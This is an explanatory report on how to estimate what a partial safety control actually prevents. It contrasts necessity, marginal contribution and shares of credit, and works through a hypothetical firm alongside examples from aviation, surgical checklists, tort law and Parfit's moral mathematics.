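# Measuring the marginal contribution of interventions that address only part of a risk

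## What it means for a control to address part of a risk

In risk management, a control is a measure that someone adopts to lower the probability or severity of a stated harm. It can be a procedure, a training course, a piece of equipment or a law. Many controls are partial, meaning that they can act on only some of the causes, routes, people or places through which the harm arises. For example, the hand-held fire extinguisher in an aircraft cabin suits a small fire in the galley but, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority notes in *Control effectiveness*, has limited value against a large fuel-spill fire. This limit does not make it a bad extinguisher, and it does not establish how many deaths airlines avoid by carrying one. Evaluators of partial controls want that kind of figure, which measures how much less harm there is because the control is in place.

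Official definitions disagree about whether a measure must work to count as a control. *Effectiveness of Risk Controls as Indicator of Safety Performance* (Roelen, van Aalst and colleagues, 2018) quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration, which defines risk controls as strategies or tools that "reduce, mitigate or eliminate" the probability of a hazard, its severity or people's exposure to it. On a strict reading, a measure that reduces none of these is not a control. The international standard ISO 31000, whose wording appears in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Control*, more cautiously defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. The cautious wording is better for an evaluator because it leaves open whether a control works, which the evaluation is meant to find out.

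### A firm with three routes to harm

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 incidents a year. Of these, 300 arise by route A, 500 by route B and 200 by route C, and each incident arises by only one route. The firm is considering control X, which acts only on route A.

The target outcome is the harm that the control is meant to reduce, counted over a stated population and period. Here it is all incidents in the firm in a year. The definition has to be exact, because a loose one can leave harm uncounted. For example, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used operative mortality as its main outcome, defined as death in hospital, or within 30 days after surgery regardless of place. If the study had counted only deaths on the ward, a patient who went home and died a week later would have been recorded as a survivor. The firm could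 make a similar mistake by narrowing its target outcome to "incidents by route A", the count on which X is sure to look most effective.

The baseline is how much of the target outcome the firm should expect without the control, with everything else as it would then be. Last year's figure is sometimes a fair estimate of the baseline, but the two can differ. Suppose the firm had 1,000 incidents last year, but its business is shrinking, so it would have 900 next year without X. If it adopts X and then records 850, X has prevented 50 incidents, not the 150 that a comparison with last year would suggest. This is why GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the office that audits US federal programmes for Congress, defines an impact evaluation as one that estimates what would have happened without the programme. Evaluators call what would have happened the counterfactual. Nobody can observe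 it, as the Inter-American Development Bank notes in its glossary, so evaluators have to estimate it from comparison groups. For simplicity, the firm's baseline stays at 1,000 from here on.

The absolute reduction is the number of incidents prevented, and the relative reduction is that number divided by the baseline. If X prevented 60 incidents a year, the absolute reduction would be 60 and the relative reduction 6%. A supplier of X, however, would probably divide by the 300 incidents on route A and report a reduction of 20%. Both percentages are correct, but readers can easily mistake the 20% for a share of all incidents, because studies and suppliers of partial controls usually report results for the part of the risk on which the control acts.

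Relative figures also hide the size of the baseline. In a 2009 study, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist, a drop of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The article *Surgical checklists* correctly reports the same result as a 47% reduction in mortality. But in Ontario, where about 0.71% of surgical patients died before hospitals took up checklists, a 47% reduction would have saved a little over three patients per 1,000, less than half as many. An evaluator therefore needs both the percentage and the baseline to make a decision.

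The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* uses "contribution" for an effect that is difficult to isolate from other causes acting at the same time. Marginal contribution has a narrower meaning. It is the difference in the target outcome with and without the control, given the other controls in place. In the case just described, the marginal contribution of X is 60 incidents a year.

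### A working control and a falling outcome

Most organisations that run controls measure them in some way, but often they measure whether the control operates rather than whether the harm has fallen. An older edition of GAO's glossary, from 2011, says that a performance measure may track a programme's activities, the products and services it delivers (outputs), or the results of those products and services (outcomes). If X were an inspection, the firm could count inspectors' hours, completed inspections, or incidents. This report treats the first two as activity measures, along with any score for how reliably the control does what its designers specified, and treats only the count of incidents as an outcome measure.

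Roelen and colleagues show how an activity measure can carry the name of effectiveness. They wanted indicators for small aviation companies, which have too few accidents to learn much from counting them. Their preferred metric looks at the occasions on which a control was challenged, meaning the occasions on which it was supposed to work:

effectiveness = 1 − (failures when challenged ÷ number of challenges)

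Their worked example, with assumed data, concerns wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. The control is the escape procedure that pilots follow when a warning sounds. In a year with 94 warnings, crews respond appropriately 65 times and inappropriately 29 times, so the effectiveness is 1 − 29/94, or 0.69. This figure is useful to an airline, but it measures how often crews follow the procedure. A crew may escape the wind shear despite responding too slowly, or fail to escape despite doing everything right, so calculating the number of accidents prevented also requires knowing how often aircraft crash after appropriate and inappropriate responses.

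Their least preferred metric comes closer to measuring an outcome, since it compares the rate of unwanted events before and after the control. They illustrate it with long grass at airports, which makes it harder for birds to find food. Counts at Dresden airport averaged 7.3 birds per observation point over short grass and 2.49 over long grass, which gives an effectiveness of 0.66. However, the unwanted event here is still the presence of a bird on the airfield, rather than a collision with an aircraft. Two-thirds fewer birds may not mean two-thirds fewer collisions, because the effect on collisions depends on which birds stay away.

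In aviation, at least, there is little support for the assumption that a control that operates well will eventually bring the outcome down, which is the reason for using activity as a stand-in for the outcome. Roelen and colleagues report limited empirical evidence on how process measures relate to outcome measures, and say that the link often rests on credible reasoning. Their group's survey of 13 aviation companies found only a few relationships between the two kinds of measure, and some of these contradicted each other.

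Under the Civil Aviation Authority's rating scheme, a control's score is its adequacy (how well the design suits a specific threat) multiplied by its reliability (how dependably it works when needed). The score is meant to apply only to that threat, and the authority sensibly warns against carrying it over to another. A high score therefore doesn't indicate how large the threat is. X could stop nine in ten of the incidents on route A and earn the top rating, while the firm still had 730 incidents a year.

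Ontario's hospitals provide the clearest real example of a control that was widely used while outcomes barely changed. The province began requiring public reporting of surgical safety checklist use in July 2010, and almost all of its large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Urbach and colleagues compared outcomes in the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

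The checklist may still have had a modest benefit. The study's 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with one on the scale of the 2009 study. The compliance figures date from 2013, well after the months that the researchers compared, and they may be wrong. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted them in an editorial that accompanied the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* took its title from his doubt. If he was right, part of the explanation is that surgical teams ticked boxes without doing the checks. Other places have seen better results. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a Scottish study with a 36.6% relative reduction in mortality, but Scotland introduced the checklist as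 part of a wider national safety programme, so it is hard to know how much of the reduction was due to the checklist. The Ontario study does show that a reader who had only the compliance figures would have wrongly expected a large fall in deaths.

### Rejecting X too soon, and accepting it too soon

People who argue about partial controls often skip measurement altogether, and they do it in two opposite ways.

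Some people reject control X as no solution because it would leave 70% of incidents untouched. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the general form of this reasoning, which he called the nirvana approach. It presents the choice as one between "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". People who take this approach look for discrepancies between the two and, when they find some, declare the real arrangement inefficient. Demsetz wanted them to compare real arrangements with each other instead. In the passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he allows that an ideal may serve as a standard, so long as people use it to judge all the practical alternatives.

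Demsetz was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that competitive markets would not put the optimal amount of resources into invention, and that optimal allocation would require financing by the government or another nonprofit agency. Demsetz agreed that markets fall short of the ideal but denied that this showed whether a government would do better. He was not writing about safety, but his point extends naturally to partial controls. Someone who rejects X because 700 incidents would remain is comparing the firm with X to a firm with no incidents, which is not an available option. The relevant comparison is with the same firm without X, or with whatever else it could buy for the money. Demsetz also thought the nirvana approach was prone to a "fallacy of the free lunch". Rejecting X on these grounds makes the same mistake, because it assumes that something could remove the other 700 incidents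 at a price the firm would pay. Hazlett's *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"* mentions the closely related "perfect solution fallacy", which is perhaps a better name for this mistake in arguments about safety.

A control can act on a real cause of harm and still not help. Others overlook this when they infer that X must help because it acts on route A, which does produce 300 incidents a year. A counterexample comes from medicine. Patients who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients in whom a drug had been shown to do this and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), after an average of ten months 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and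 flecainide, had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs may well have been suppressing the irregular beats. The American College of Cardiology, in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), accepts that they can do so at first, but concludes that this suppression does not improve survival and can increase mortality. One trial of two drugs is enough to refute the inference, though it doesn't show how often controls backfire.

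The economist George Stigler told a story that illustrates both errors. In Peirce's retelling in *Alligators in Nirvana*, two singers enter an opera competition. The first performs with some flaws, and the judge gives the prize to the second without hearing her. He marks down the first singer for being imperfect and credits the second with a performance that nobody has measured. A firm makes the same errors if it drops X because 700 incidents remain, then puts the money into some new scheme for route B because route B is the biggest problem.

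The running example shows why neither argument can settle the matter. Routes B and C stay at 500 and 200 incidents throughout, and only the result on route A varies.

| Incidents by route A with X | All incidents with X | Marginal contribution of X | Relative reduction in all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 240 | 940 | 60 | 6% |
| 30 | 730 | 270 | 27% |
| 360 | 1,060 | −60 | −6% (an increase) |

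In every row, X leaves the 700 incidents on routes B and C untouched, and it acts on a real cause. Both statements are true whether X prevents 270 incidents, prevents none or adds 60, so the firm cannot use either to work out which row it is in. The first does imply that X cannot prevent more than 300 incidents, and the second rules out the possibility that X is useless because it acts on something that never caused harm. The firm still has to find out what happens on route A.

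An evaluator can first establish what the decision depends on: whether some stated result would fail without X, how much X adds, or how much of a joint reduction to credit to X. The evaluator can then estimate how many incidents X could prevent at most, and how many it does prevent given the firm's other controls. The second estimate involves deciding how to count incidents that two controls would each have stopped. The next question is whether the prevented incidents happen anyway through route B or route C. After that, the firm can ask whether the reduction is large enough, and whether to keep X, extend it or drop it.

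## Choosing between necessity, marginal contribution and share

The number of incidents that control X prevents doesn't show whether X is necessary for meeting a target. So a safety manager who worries about missing the target needs to know whether X is necessary, while a finance director who could spend the money elsewhere needs to know its marginal contribution. The head of the team that runs X, who wants credit for last year's improvement, needs to know X's share of it.

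### The three tests

Let S be the set of controls that the firm has in place, and R(S) the number of incidents a year it should expect with those controls. For any control i in the set:

marginal contribution of i = R(S without i) − R(S)

Control i is necessary for a target T if the firm meets the target with i and misses it without i:

R(S) ≤ T and R(S without i) > T

A control's share is the part of the total reduction, R(no controls) − R(S), that a stated rule assigns to it, with the shares of all the controls adding up to the total. Many rules are possible. The Shapley value, described in the section on dividing an effect, averages a control's marginal contributions over the possible combinations of other controls.

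Suppose X prevents 120 of the 300 incidents on route A, and another control, Y, prevents 150 of the 500 on route B. The firm then has 1,000 incidents with neither control, 880 with X alone, 850 with Y alone and 730 with both. Its target is 900 or fewer.

If the firm has only X, then X is necessary, since the firm meets the target with 880 incidents and would miss it with 1,000. Once the firm adds Y, X stops being necessary, because Y alone would keep the firm at 850, though X still prevents 120 incidents a year. Y isn't necessary either, because X alone would keep the firm at 880. But a manager who dropped both controls because neither was necessary would return the firm to 1,000 incidents.

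Now suppose the target is 700. The firm misses it with X (730) and without X (850), so X isn't necessary for meeting it. X is still useful, because it prevents the same 120 incidents as before.

In the reverse case, a control is necessary to meet the target but currently adds nothing. Suppose the firm installs an alarm on route C but hasn't hired anyone to respond to it. The alarm prevents no incidents. If the firm hired a responder, the two together would prevent 80 incidents and bring the total down to 650. A responder without an alarm would prevent none, so the firm cannot meet a target of 700 with any combination of these controls that leaves out the alarm.

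| Controls in place | Control tested | Target | Incidents with it | Incidents without it | Necessary for the target? | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 900 | 880 | 1,000 | Yes | 120 |
| X and Y | X | 900 | 730 | 850 | No | 120 |
| X and Y | X | 700 | 730 | 850 | No (the firm misses the target either way) | 120 |
| X, Y and the alarm | Alarm | 700 | 730 | 730 | No, but every package that meets the target includes it | 0 |

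There is a simple relation between necessity and marginal contribution. When the firm has both X and Y, X is necessary for every target from 730 to 849, which is 120 possible targets, the same number as its marginal contribution. So a control that prevents more incidents is necessary for more targets. Whether it is necessary for the firm's actual target also depends on where the managers happened to set that target. A control that prevents a single incident would be necessary if the firm met its target with nothing to spare. (Trade law uses "necessary" in a different sense, which comes up later with the question of whether a contribution is large enough.)

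### When two causes would each have been enough

Lawyers have long used a necessity test, called the but-for test, to decide who caused a harm. Under this test, an act caused a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. As Lando and Schweizer (2021) describe in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, a careless person therefore owes at most the difference between the victim's actual loss and the loss the victim would have suffered had the person taken care. This difference is the person's marginal contribution to the harm, and the measure works well when only one person is careless.

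The but-for test works badly when two causes would each have been enough. If two people light fires at the same moment, and either fire would have burned down the house, the house would still have burned if only one of them had acted. Neither person is a but-for cause, so neither has to pay. Courts have sometimes dealt with this by counting an act as a cause if it was sufficient for the harm. But if three people push a car over a cliff when two could have done it, no single push was necessary or sufficient.

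For such cases, the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third), a summary of US tort law, suggests the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An act counts as a cause if it belongs to a group of acts that took place and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without it. Any two of the people pushing the car were enough and one alone was not, so each of the three pushes counts as a cause.

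With a target of 900, the firm's controls X and Y are in the same position as the people who lit the fires. Either control alone would have met the target, so neither passes the but-for test, but both pass the NESS test. This fits the ordinary judgment that X and Y are the reason the firm met its target. However, NESS gives only a yes or a no, however much a control contributes. Suppose the firm also has a control Z that prevents one incident a year, and the target is 879. X alone leaves 880 incidents, but X and Z together leave 879, so Z is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Z therefore gets the same "yes" as Y, which would have met the target on its own.

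Anyone who uses a but-for test also has to decide what "without" means. Lando and Schweizer give the example of a cricket ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot wall but built a nine-foot one. A ball flies over at more than ten feet and does some damage. The damage would still have happened with a proper wall, but not if there had been no cricket. Most scholars think courts compare what happened with what would have happened under due care, so the owner would not be liable. An evaluator faces the same choice. If the firm would replace X with a basic version that prevents 70 incidents, the marginal contribution of X is 50 over that replacement and 120 over having nothing on route A.

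The British case *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* concerned a partial control. A worker developed a lung disease after years of breathing silica dust from a pneumatic hammer and swing grinders. Nobody knew how to prevent the hammer's dust, but the grinders had an extraction system that the employer had allowed to become ineffective. Even a working extraction system would therefore have removed only some of the dust. The House of Lords held that it was enough for the grinders' dust to have "materially contributed" to the disease, and Lord Reid thought any contribution too large to be trivial was material.

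Some judges have read this as an alternative to the but-for test. Foster (2023), in *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for'*, argues that it is an application of that test, because the dust from both sources together caused the disease, and without the grinders' dust the harm "would not have occurred as it did". Much depends on how "as it did" is read. If the harm is this exact degree of disease, almost any reduction in dust would have changed it, so almost any control that has some effect will count as necessary. If the harm is having the disease at all, a finding of material contribution leaves open whether working extraction would have prevented it. A court can decide liability, yes or no, on this basis, but an evaluator needs to know how much less disease there would have been, which requires evidence on how the disease varies with the dose of dust.

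### How often a control is decisive

In the firm's example, R(S) is a yearly total. People also ask about single cases, such as whether a particular worker who used a safety device stayed safe because of it. In *Probabilities of causation*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two quantities for such questions. The probability of necessity is the probability that an event would not have happened without a cause, given that both happened. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the cause would have produced the event, given that both were absent. The two can differ widely. A fire in a room would not have broken out without oxygen, but filling a room with oxygen doesn't usually start a fire.

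Both quantities depend on a counterfactual, so frequencies alone do not in general reveal them. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that they can be calculated under two assumptions. The first is no confounding, meaning that people with and without the cause would respond to it alike, as they would on average in a randomised trial. The second is monotonicity, meaning that the cause never stops the event from happening in anyone. The probability of necessity is then:

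(probability of the event with the cause − probability without it) ÷ probability with it

To apply this to a control, let the event be "no harm", with p0 as the risk of harm without the control and p1 as the risk with it. The formula becomes:

probability of necessity = (p0 − p1) ÷ (1 − p1)

Monotonicity now means that the control never harms anyone who would have been safe without it.

Suppose p0 is 10% and p1 is 6%. Out of 1,000 people without the control, 100 come to harm. Out of 1,000 similar people with it, 60 come to harm and 940 stay safe. Of those 940, 900 would have been safe anyway, so the control was decisive for 40 of them, or 4.3%. The control also cuts the risk by 40%. That 40% is also the probability of sufficiency, since 40 of the 100 people who come to harm without the control would have been safe with it. A critic can say that the control made no difference in 96% of safe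 outcomes while a supplier says that it prevents 40% of the harm, because the same 40 people are 4.3% of the 940 who stay safe with the control and 40% of the 100 who come to harm without it.

When harm is rare, the probability of necessity must be low. Even a perfect control, with p1 at zero, is necessary for only a fraction p0 of safe outcomes. If one person in 1,000 would be harmed without the control, it is necessary for one safe outcome in 1,000. A low probability of necessity may therefore reflect how rare the harm is, and it is not a good reason to drop a control.

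Without monotonicity, the 4.3% is only a lower bound, and Tian and Pearl's bounds give an upper limit of 10.6%. At that limit, the control protects all 100 people who would otherwise have come to harm, and harms 60 others who would have been safe. A trial would record the same 6% risk whether this happened or the control harmed no one. Such harm is plausible for medicines, since the heart drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial raised the number of deaths. For graded outcomes, such as no injury, minor injury and serious injury, *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the approach, and again gives only bounds when its assumptions fail. The marginal contribution is easier to establish because it is 40 fewer people harmed per 1,000 whether or not the control harms anyone. An evaluator can therefore estimate it from a randomised trial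 without assuming monotonicity.

Courts usually face this problem after someone has come to harm and the defendant had left out the control. The missing control is then the cause, and its probability of necessity is (10 − 6) ÷ 10, or 40%. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required the relative risk to exceed two, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above 50%. Here the relative risk is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, so the claimant would lose, although the control would have spared 40% of such people. The rule is conservative, because 40% is again a lower bound if monotonicity fails. Courts don't always follow the rule. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, in which exposure to asbestos at work had raised the claimant's relative risk of mesothelioma to only about 1.18.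 The UK Supreme Court still held the occupational exposure fully responsible, because it had materially increased the risk.

Probabilities of necessity can add up to more than 100% when there are two causes. Luo and colleagues use older data on lung cancer, in which the risk was 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For a worker with both exposures who develops cancer, the formula gives a probability of necessity of about 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos, or 164% in total. The same problem arises with the firm's alarm and responder. Once the firm has both, removing either one adds 80 incidents, but the two together prevent only 80.

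Making the shares add up to 100% requires choosing a rule for dividing responsibility. Luo and colleagues give a cause all the responsibility when it alone was active, and half when both causes were. Under this rule, 51.77% of the responsibility goes to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to the worker's background risk. This is a reasonable way to divide blame, but it gives each cause half both when the cancer required the two exposures together and when either would have been enough. Removing the asbestos would have prevented the cancer in the first case but not in the second. An employer deciding whether to remove the asbestos needs to know how likely each case is, and a 50% share doesn't distinguish between them.

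### Parfit's argument against shares

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against using shares to decide what to do. He opens the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" by rejecting what he calls the share-of-the-total view, on which each of the people who together produce a benefit produces an equal part of it.

Suppose floodwater has trapped a hundred miners. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that would save them, and four are ready to go without you. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. You should save the ten, because they will die if you join the four, and the miners will be saved whatever you do. The share-of-the-total view wrongly implies that you should join, because your share of the hundred lives saved by five people would be 20, which is more than ten.

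One could repair the view by subtracting from your share whatever your joining takes away from the others' shares. Each of the other four would have had a share of 25 lives without you and has 20 with you, so you take away 20 in total and your corrected share is zero. That is the right answer, but the repaired view fails in Parfit's second case, where only four people, including you, can reach the platform, and all hundred miners will die if any of you stays away. You could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25, so even under the repaired view you should save the 50, which results in a net loss of 50 lives.

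Another way to repair the share view is to add what your joining contributes to the other rescuers' shares. Your own share is 25 people, and you enable three others to have shares of 25 each, so your total is 100. This is the right answer, but each of the four rescuers now has a total of 100, and these totals add up to 400 when only 100 people were in danger. Parfit accepts this and points out that the result is no longer a share. It is the difference between what happens if you act and what happens if you don't, which is a marginal contribution.

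The firm can make the same mistake as in the second rescue when it sets its budget. Suppose it already has the alarm and can afford either the responder or a control W that would prevent 60 incidents. Hiring the responder would prevent 80, because the alarm is already there. But if the firm splits those 80 equally between the alarm and the responder, the responder's share is 40, and W looks like the better purchase.

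Marginal contributions are awkward to use when more people act than are needed. If five people stand on the platform and four would have been enough, none of them makes any difference, yet together they save a hundred lives. Similarly, if two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, each can say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, and says that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To exclude bystanders, such as the dancer Fred Astaire in his example, he limits the set to the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. But with five people on the platform there is no single smallest group, since any two of them could have stopped the rescue by leaving. So he adds that a person who believes that a group is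 already large enough has no moral reason to join it.

This last point also applies to controls. If the firm only cares about staying at or below 900 incidents and has both X and Y, it can remove either one. It must then recalculate the marginal contributions before removing anything else, because the control it kept has become necessary. The mistake of dropping both comes from relying on figures calculated before the first was removed.

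### Very small contributions

Parfit also discusses contributions so small that people are tempted to count them as nothing, such as a small chance of a large benefit. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large marginal US state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average benefit to one American of the better candidate winning, which may easily outweigh the trouble of going to vote. The same reasoning applies to safety engineering. If each of many components in many reactors has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. A control that removes this chance from one component does very little on any given day but may still be worth installing.

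This kind of calculation depends on a good estimate of the chance. Suppose a plant fails if more than 100 of its valves stick, and about 20 usually do. A control that frees one valve has almost no chance of preventing a failure, so it would be wrong to credit it with a hundredth of a prevented failure. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* rejects the broader claim, made by Parfit and several other philosophers, that expected consequences explain why individuals should act when one act seems to make no difference.

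Another kind is an effect that nobody could notice. In a case that Parfit adapts from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which takes it to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to feel. Parfit concludes that pain can become slightly less bad without the sufferer noticing. Otherwise, going from 100 pints to 101 would bring no relief, nor would going from 101 to 102, and so on up to 1,000, and the men would, absurdly, be no better off with a full pint each than with a tenth of a pint. He adds that people who reject this conclusion must still accept that the thousand pints together do a great deal of good.

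Several philosophers have challenged Parfit's arguments for this conclusion. Shrader-Frechette (1987), who had in mind the many people whom Chernobyl and Bhopal may have harmed imperceptibly, agrees that such effects matter but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, criticizes his appeal to groups. She considers a version of another of his cases, in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. No single notch makes a difference the victim can feel, but together they cause terrible pain. Each torturer can say that his turn made no difference and that he therefore isn't part of the group that did the harm. Parfit has to explain why the torturer is part of it, and Nefsky reports that he admitted in 1986 that his principles for picking out the group fail, because they exclude the acts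 he wanted to include.

Later work has not settled the matter. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that any solution must start from an act's ability to influence the outcome. She proposes that an act can help without making a difference. *What is the point of helping?* objects that her account goes wrong in some cases, so that people may have no reason to help in any.

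This dispute matters less to an evaluator of controls than it might seem. Parfit's objection to shares rests on the first two rescues, where one person's choice clearly changes how many people die, so it holds even if his account of groups is wrong. Most controls on accidents also prevent harm that people would certainly notice. If a control prevents one incident in 1,000, the effect is too small for the firm to see in its yearly count, but the person who would have been hurt avoids an injury they would have felt. However, the importance of such a small effect is not evidence that the control has one.

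### Matching the test to the decision

The necessity test is best for design requirements. A regulator writing a minimum specification, or an engineer identifying the parts a system cannot do without, should state the target and check every realistically available package. Testing only the current package would lead the firm to discard the alarm, even though every package that meets a target of 700 must include it.

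To decide whether to buy, keep or drop a control, the firm should use its marginal contribution, calculated for the controls the firm will actually have. Necessity is a poor substitute because, in the table, X goes from necessary to unnecessary while preventing 120 incidents throughout. If controls depend on each other, the firm should also evaluate them together. The alarm adds nothing now, but the alarm and a responder would together prevent 80 incidents, so it makes sense to keep the alarm if the firm is seriously considering hiring a responder.

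Shares are useful for dividing credit or blame, for instance when the firm pays bonuses to the teams behind X and Y. Using but-for credit for this can weaken incentives. Lando and Schweizer show that when two injurers could each cause the harm alone, both may end up careless under the but-for test. If each expects the other to be careless, neither expects to owe anything, so neither has a reason to take precautions. In their model, NESS and the Shapley value both give injurers the right incentives when the injurers act at the same time. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value. The firm could create a similar problem if it pays each team only when the target would have been missed without that team's control, because neither team would earn anything while both controls work.

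Credit for past results can mislead people who use it to decide what to do next. Luo and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where companies often credit a sale entirely to the last advert the customer clicked. A customer may see a display advert before clicking on a search advert, and studies have found that display adverts make people respond more strongly to later search adverts. An advertiser who cut the display adverts because they had received no credit would probably make fewer sales through search adverts.

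## Working out the most a partial control could achieve

An evaluator can often put an upper limit on a control's marginal contribution before collecting new data. Sometimes the limit is enough to rule out the control, because even a perfect version would prevent too little. Evaluators can also use the limit to identify claims that cannot be true because they credit the control with more than it could achieve.

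### Reach, coverage and efficacy

The calculation starts with a list of the routes by which the harm arises and each route's fraction of the total. For the firm, these are 30% for route A, 50% for route B and 20% for route C. The evaluator then needs three numbers for the control. Reach is the fraction of the whole risk that the control could affect if the firm applied it everywhere and it worked perfectly. Coverage is the fraction of this reachable risk to which the firm does apply it, and efficacy is the fraction of harm that it prevents there. Then:

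harm prevented = baseline × reach × coverage × efficacy

Control X acts only on route A, so its reach is 0.30. Suppose the firm has applied it to half of route A, where it prevents 80% of incidents. It then prevents 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12 of the 1,000 incidents the firm would otherwise have each year, or 120. With full coverage and perfect efficacy it would prevent 300, so a supplier who promises that X will cut all incidents by 40% must be wrong. If the firm only knows that route A produces 25% to 35% of incidents, the ceiling is 250 to 350, and X currently prevents 100 to 140.

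The same calculation shows which factor is worth improving.

| Version of X | Reach | Coverage | Efficacy | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 120 |
| Perfect efficacy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 150 |
| Full coverage | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 240 |
| Redesigned to act on half of route B as well | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 220 |
| Full coverage and perfect efficacy | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |

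The factor with the lowest value has the most room for improvement. For X this is reach, but reach depends on how the control works, and changing it usually means buying a different control. Of the other two, coverage is the better place to start, because ten more percentage points of coverage would prevent 24 more incidents, compared with 15 for the same gain in efficacy. Working on efficacy first makes sense only if a point of efficacy costs less than about five-eighths as much as a point of coverage.

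The fractions should describe the risk as it would be without the control, which is easy to get wrong when the control is already running. With X in place, the firm records 880 incidents, of which 180 are on route A, so X appears to reach only 20% of the risk. The same problem arises with traffic deaths. Of the 40,901 people killed on US roads in 2023, 59% were in cars, pickups, SUVs or vans, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's fact sheet *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Seat belts in these vehicles don't protect pedestrians or motorcyclists, so their reach appears to be at most 59%. But the death count leaves out people whom belts saved, and including them would raise the figure.

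The ceiling of 300 also depends on each incident arising by only one route. When an incident requires two causes, the fractions attributed to the causes can add up to more than 100% (see the section on dividing an effect). The ceiling also does not account for prevented incidents that reappear by another route.

### When the records don't show the cause

Often nobody can sort cases by route. Records may show that an injured worker used an old machine without showing whether the machine caused the injury. Epidemiologists handle this with the population attributable fraction, an idea that *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* traces to Levin's work on cancer in 1953. For a factor that people either are or are not exposed to, Levin's formula is:

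attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of the population exposed to the factor, and RR is the relative risk, meaning the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people.

Suppose 400 of a factory's 1,000 workers use old machines and have a 3% risk of injury each year, while the other 600 have a 1% risk. The factory should expect 12 injuries in the first group and 6 in the second. With p = 0.4 and RR = 3, the attributable fraction is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%. A direct count gives the same result. If everyone had the 1% risk, the factory would expect 10 injuries instead of 18, a 44% reduction.

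*Estimating risk factor attributable burden* defines the fraction as the population's risk minus the risk of unexposed people, divided by the population's risk. If unexposed people have risk I, the population as a whole has risk I × (1 + p(RR − 1)), and I cancels out of the division, which gives the formula.

The old machines' users account for 12 of the 18 injuries, or 67%, but 4 of those 12 would have happened anyway at the ordinary 1% risk. The 67% figure therefore overstates the share of injuries that a control on the machines could prevent.

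Even the 44% is right only if the old machines cause the extra injuries. If the factory gives the old machines to its newest workers, inexperience could explain some or all of the difference. Levin's formula therefore assumes no confounding, as does the formula for the probability of necessity. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* points out that if no causal link were required, one could attribute heart disease to visits to the doctor.

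A further assumption is that removing the factor would give exposed people the same risk as unexposed people and change nothing else that matters. This assumption may be false even when the factor is a cause. For example, lung cancer attributable to smoking comes from past exposure, so someone who quits today doesn't immediately have the risk of a person who never smoked. Age is associated with a large fraction of deaths, but no intervention can remove it.

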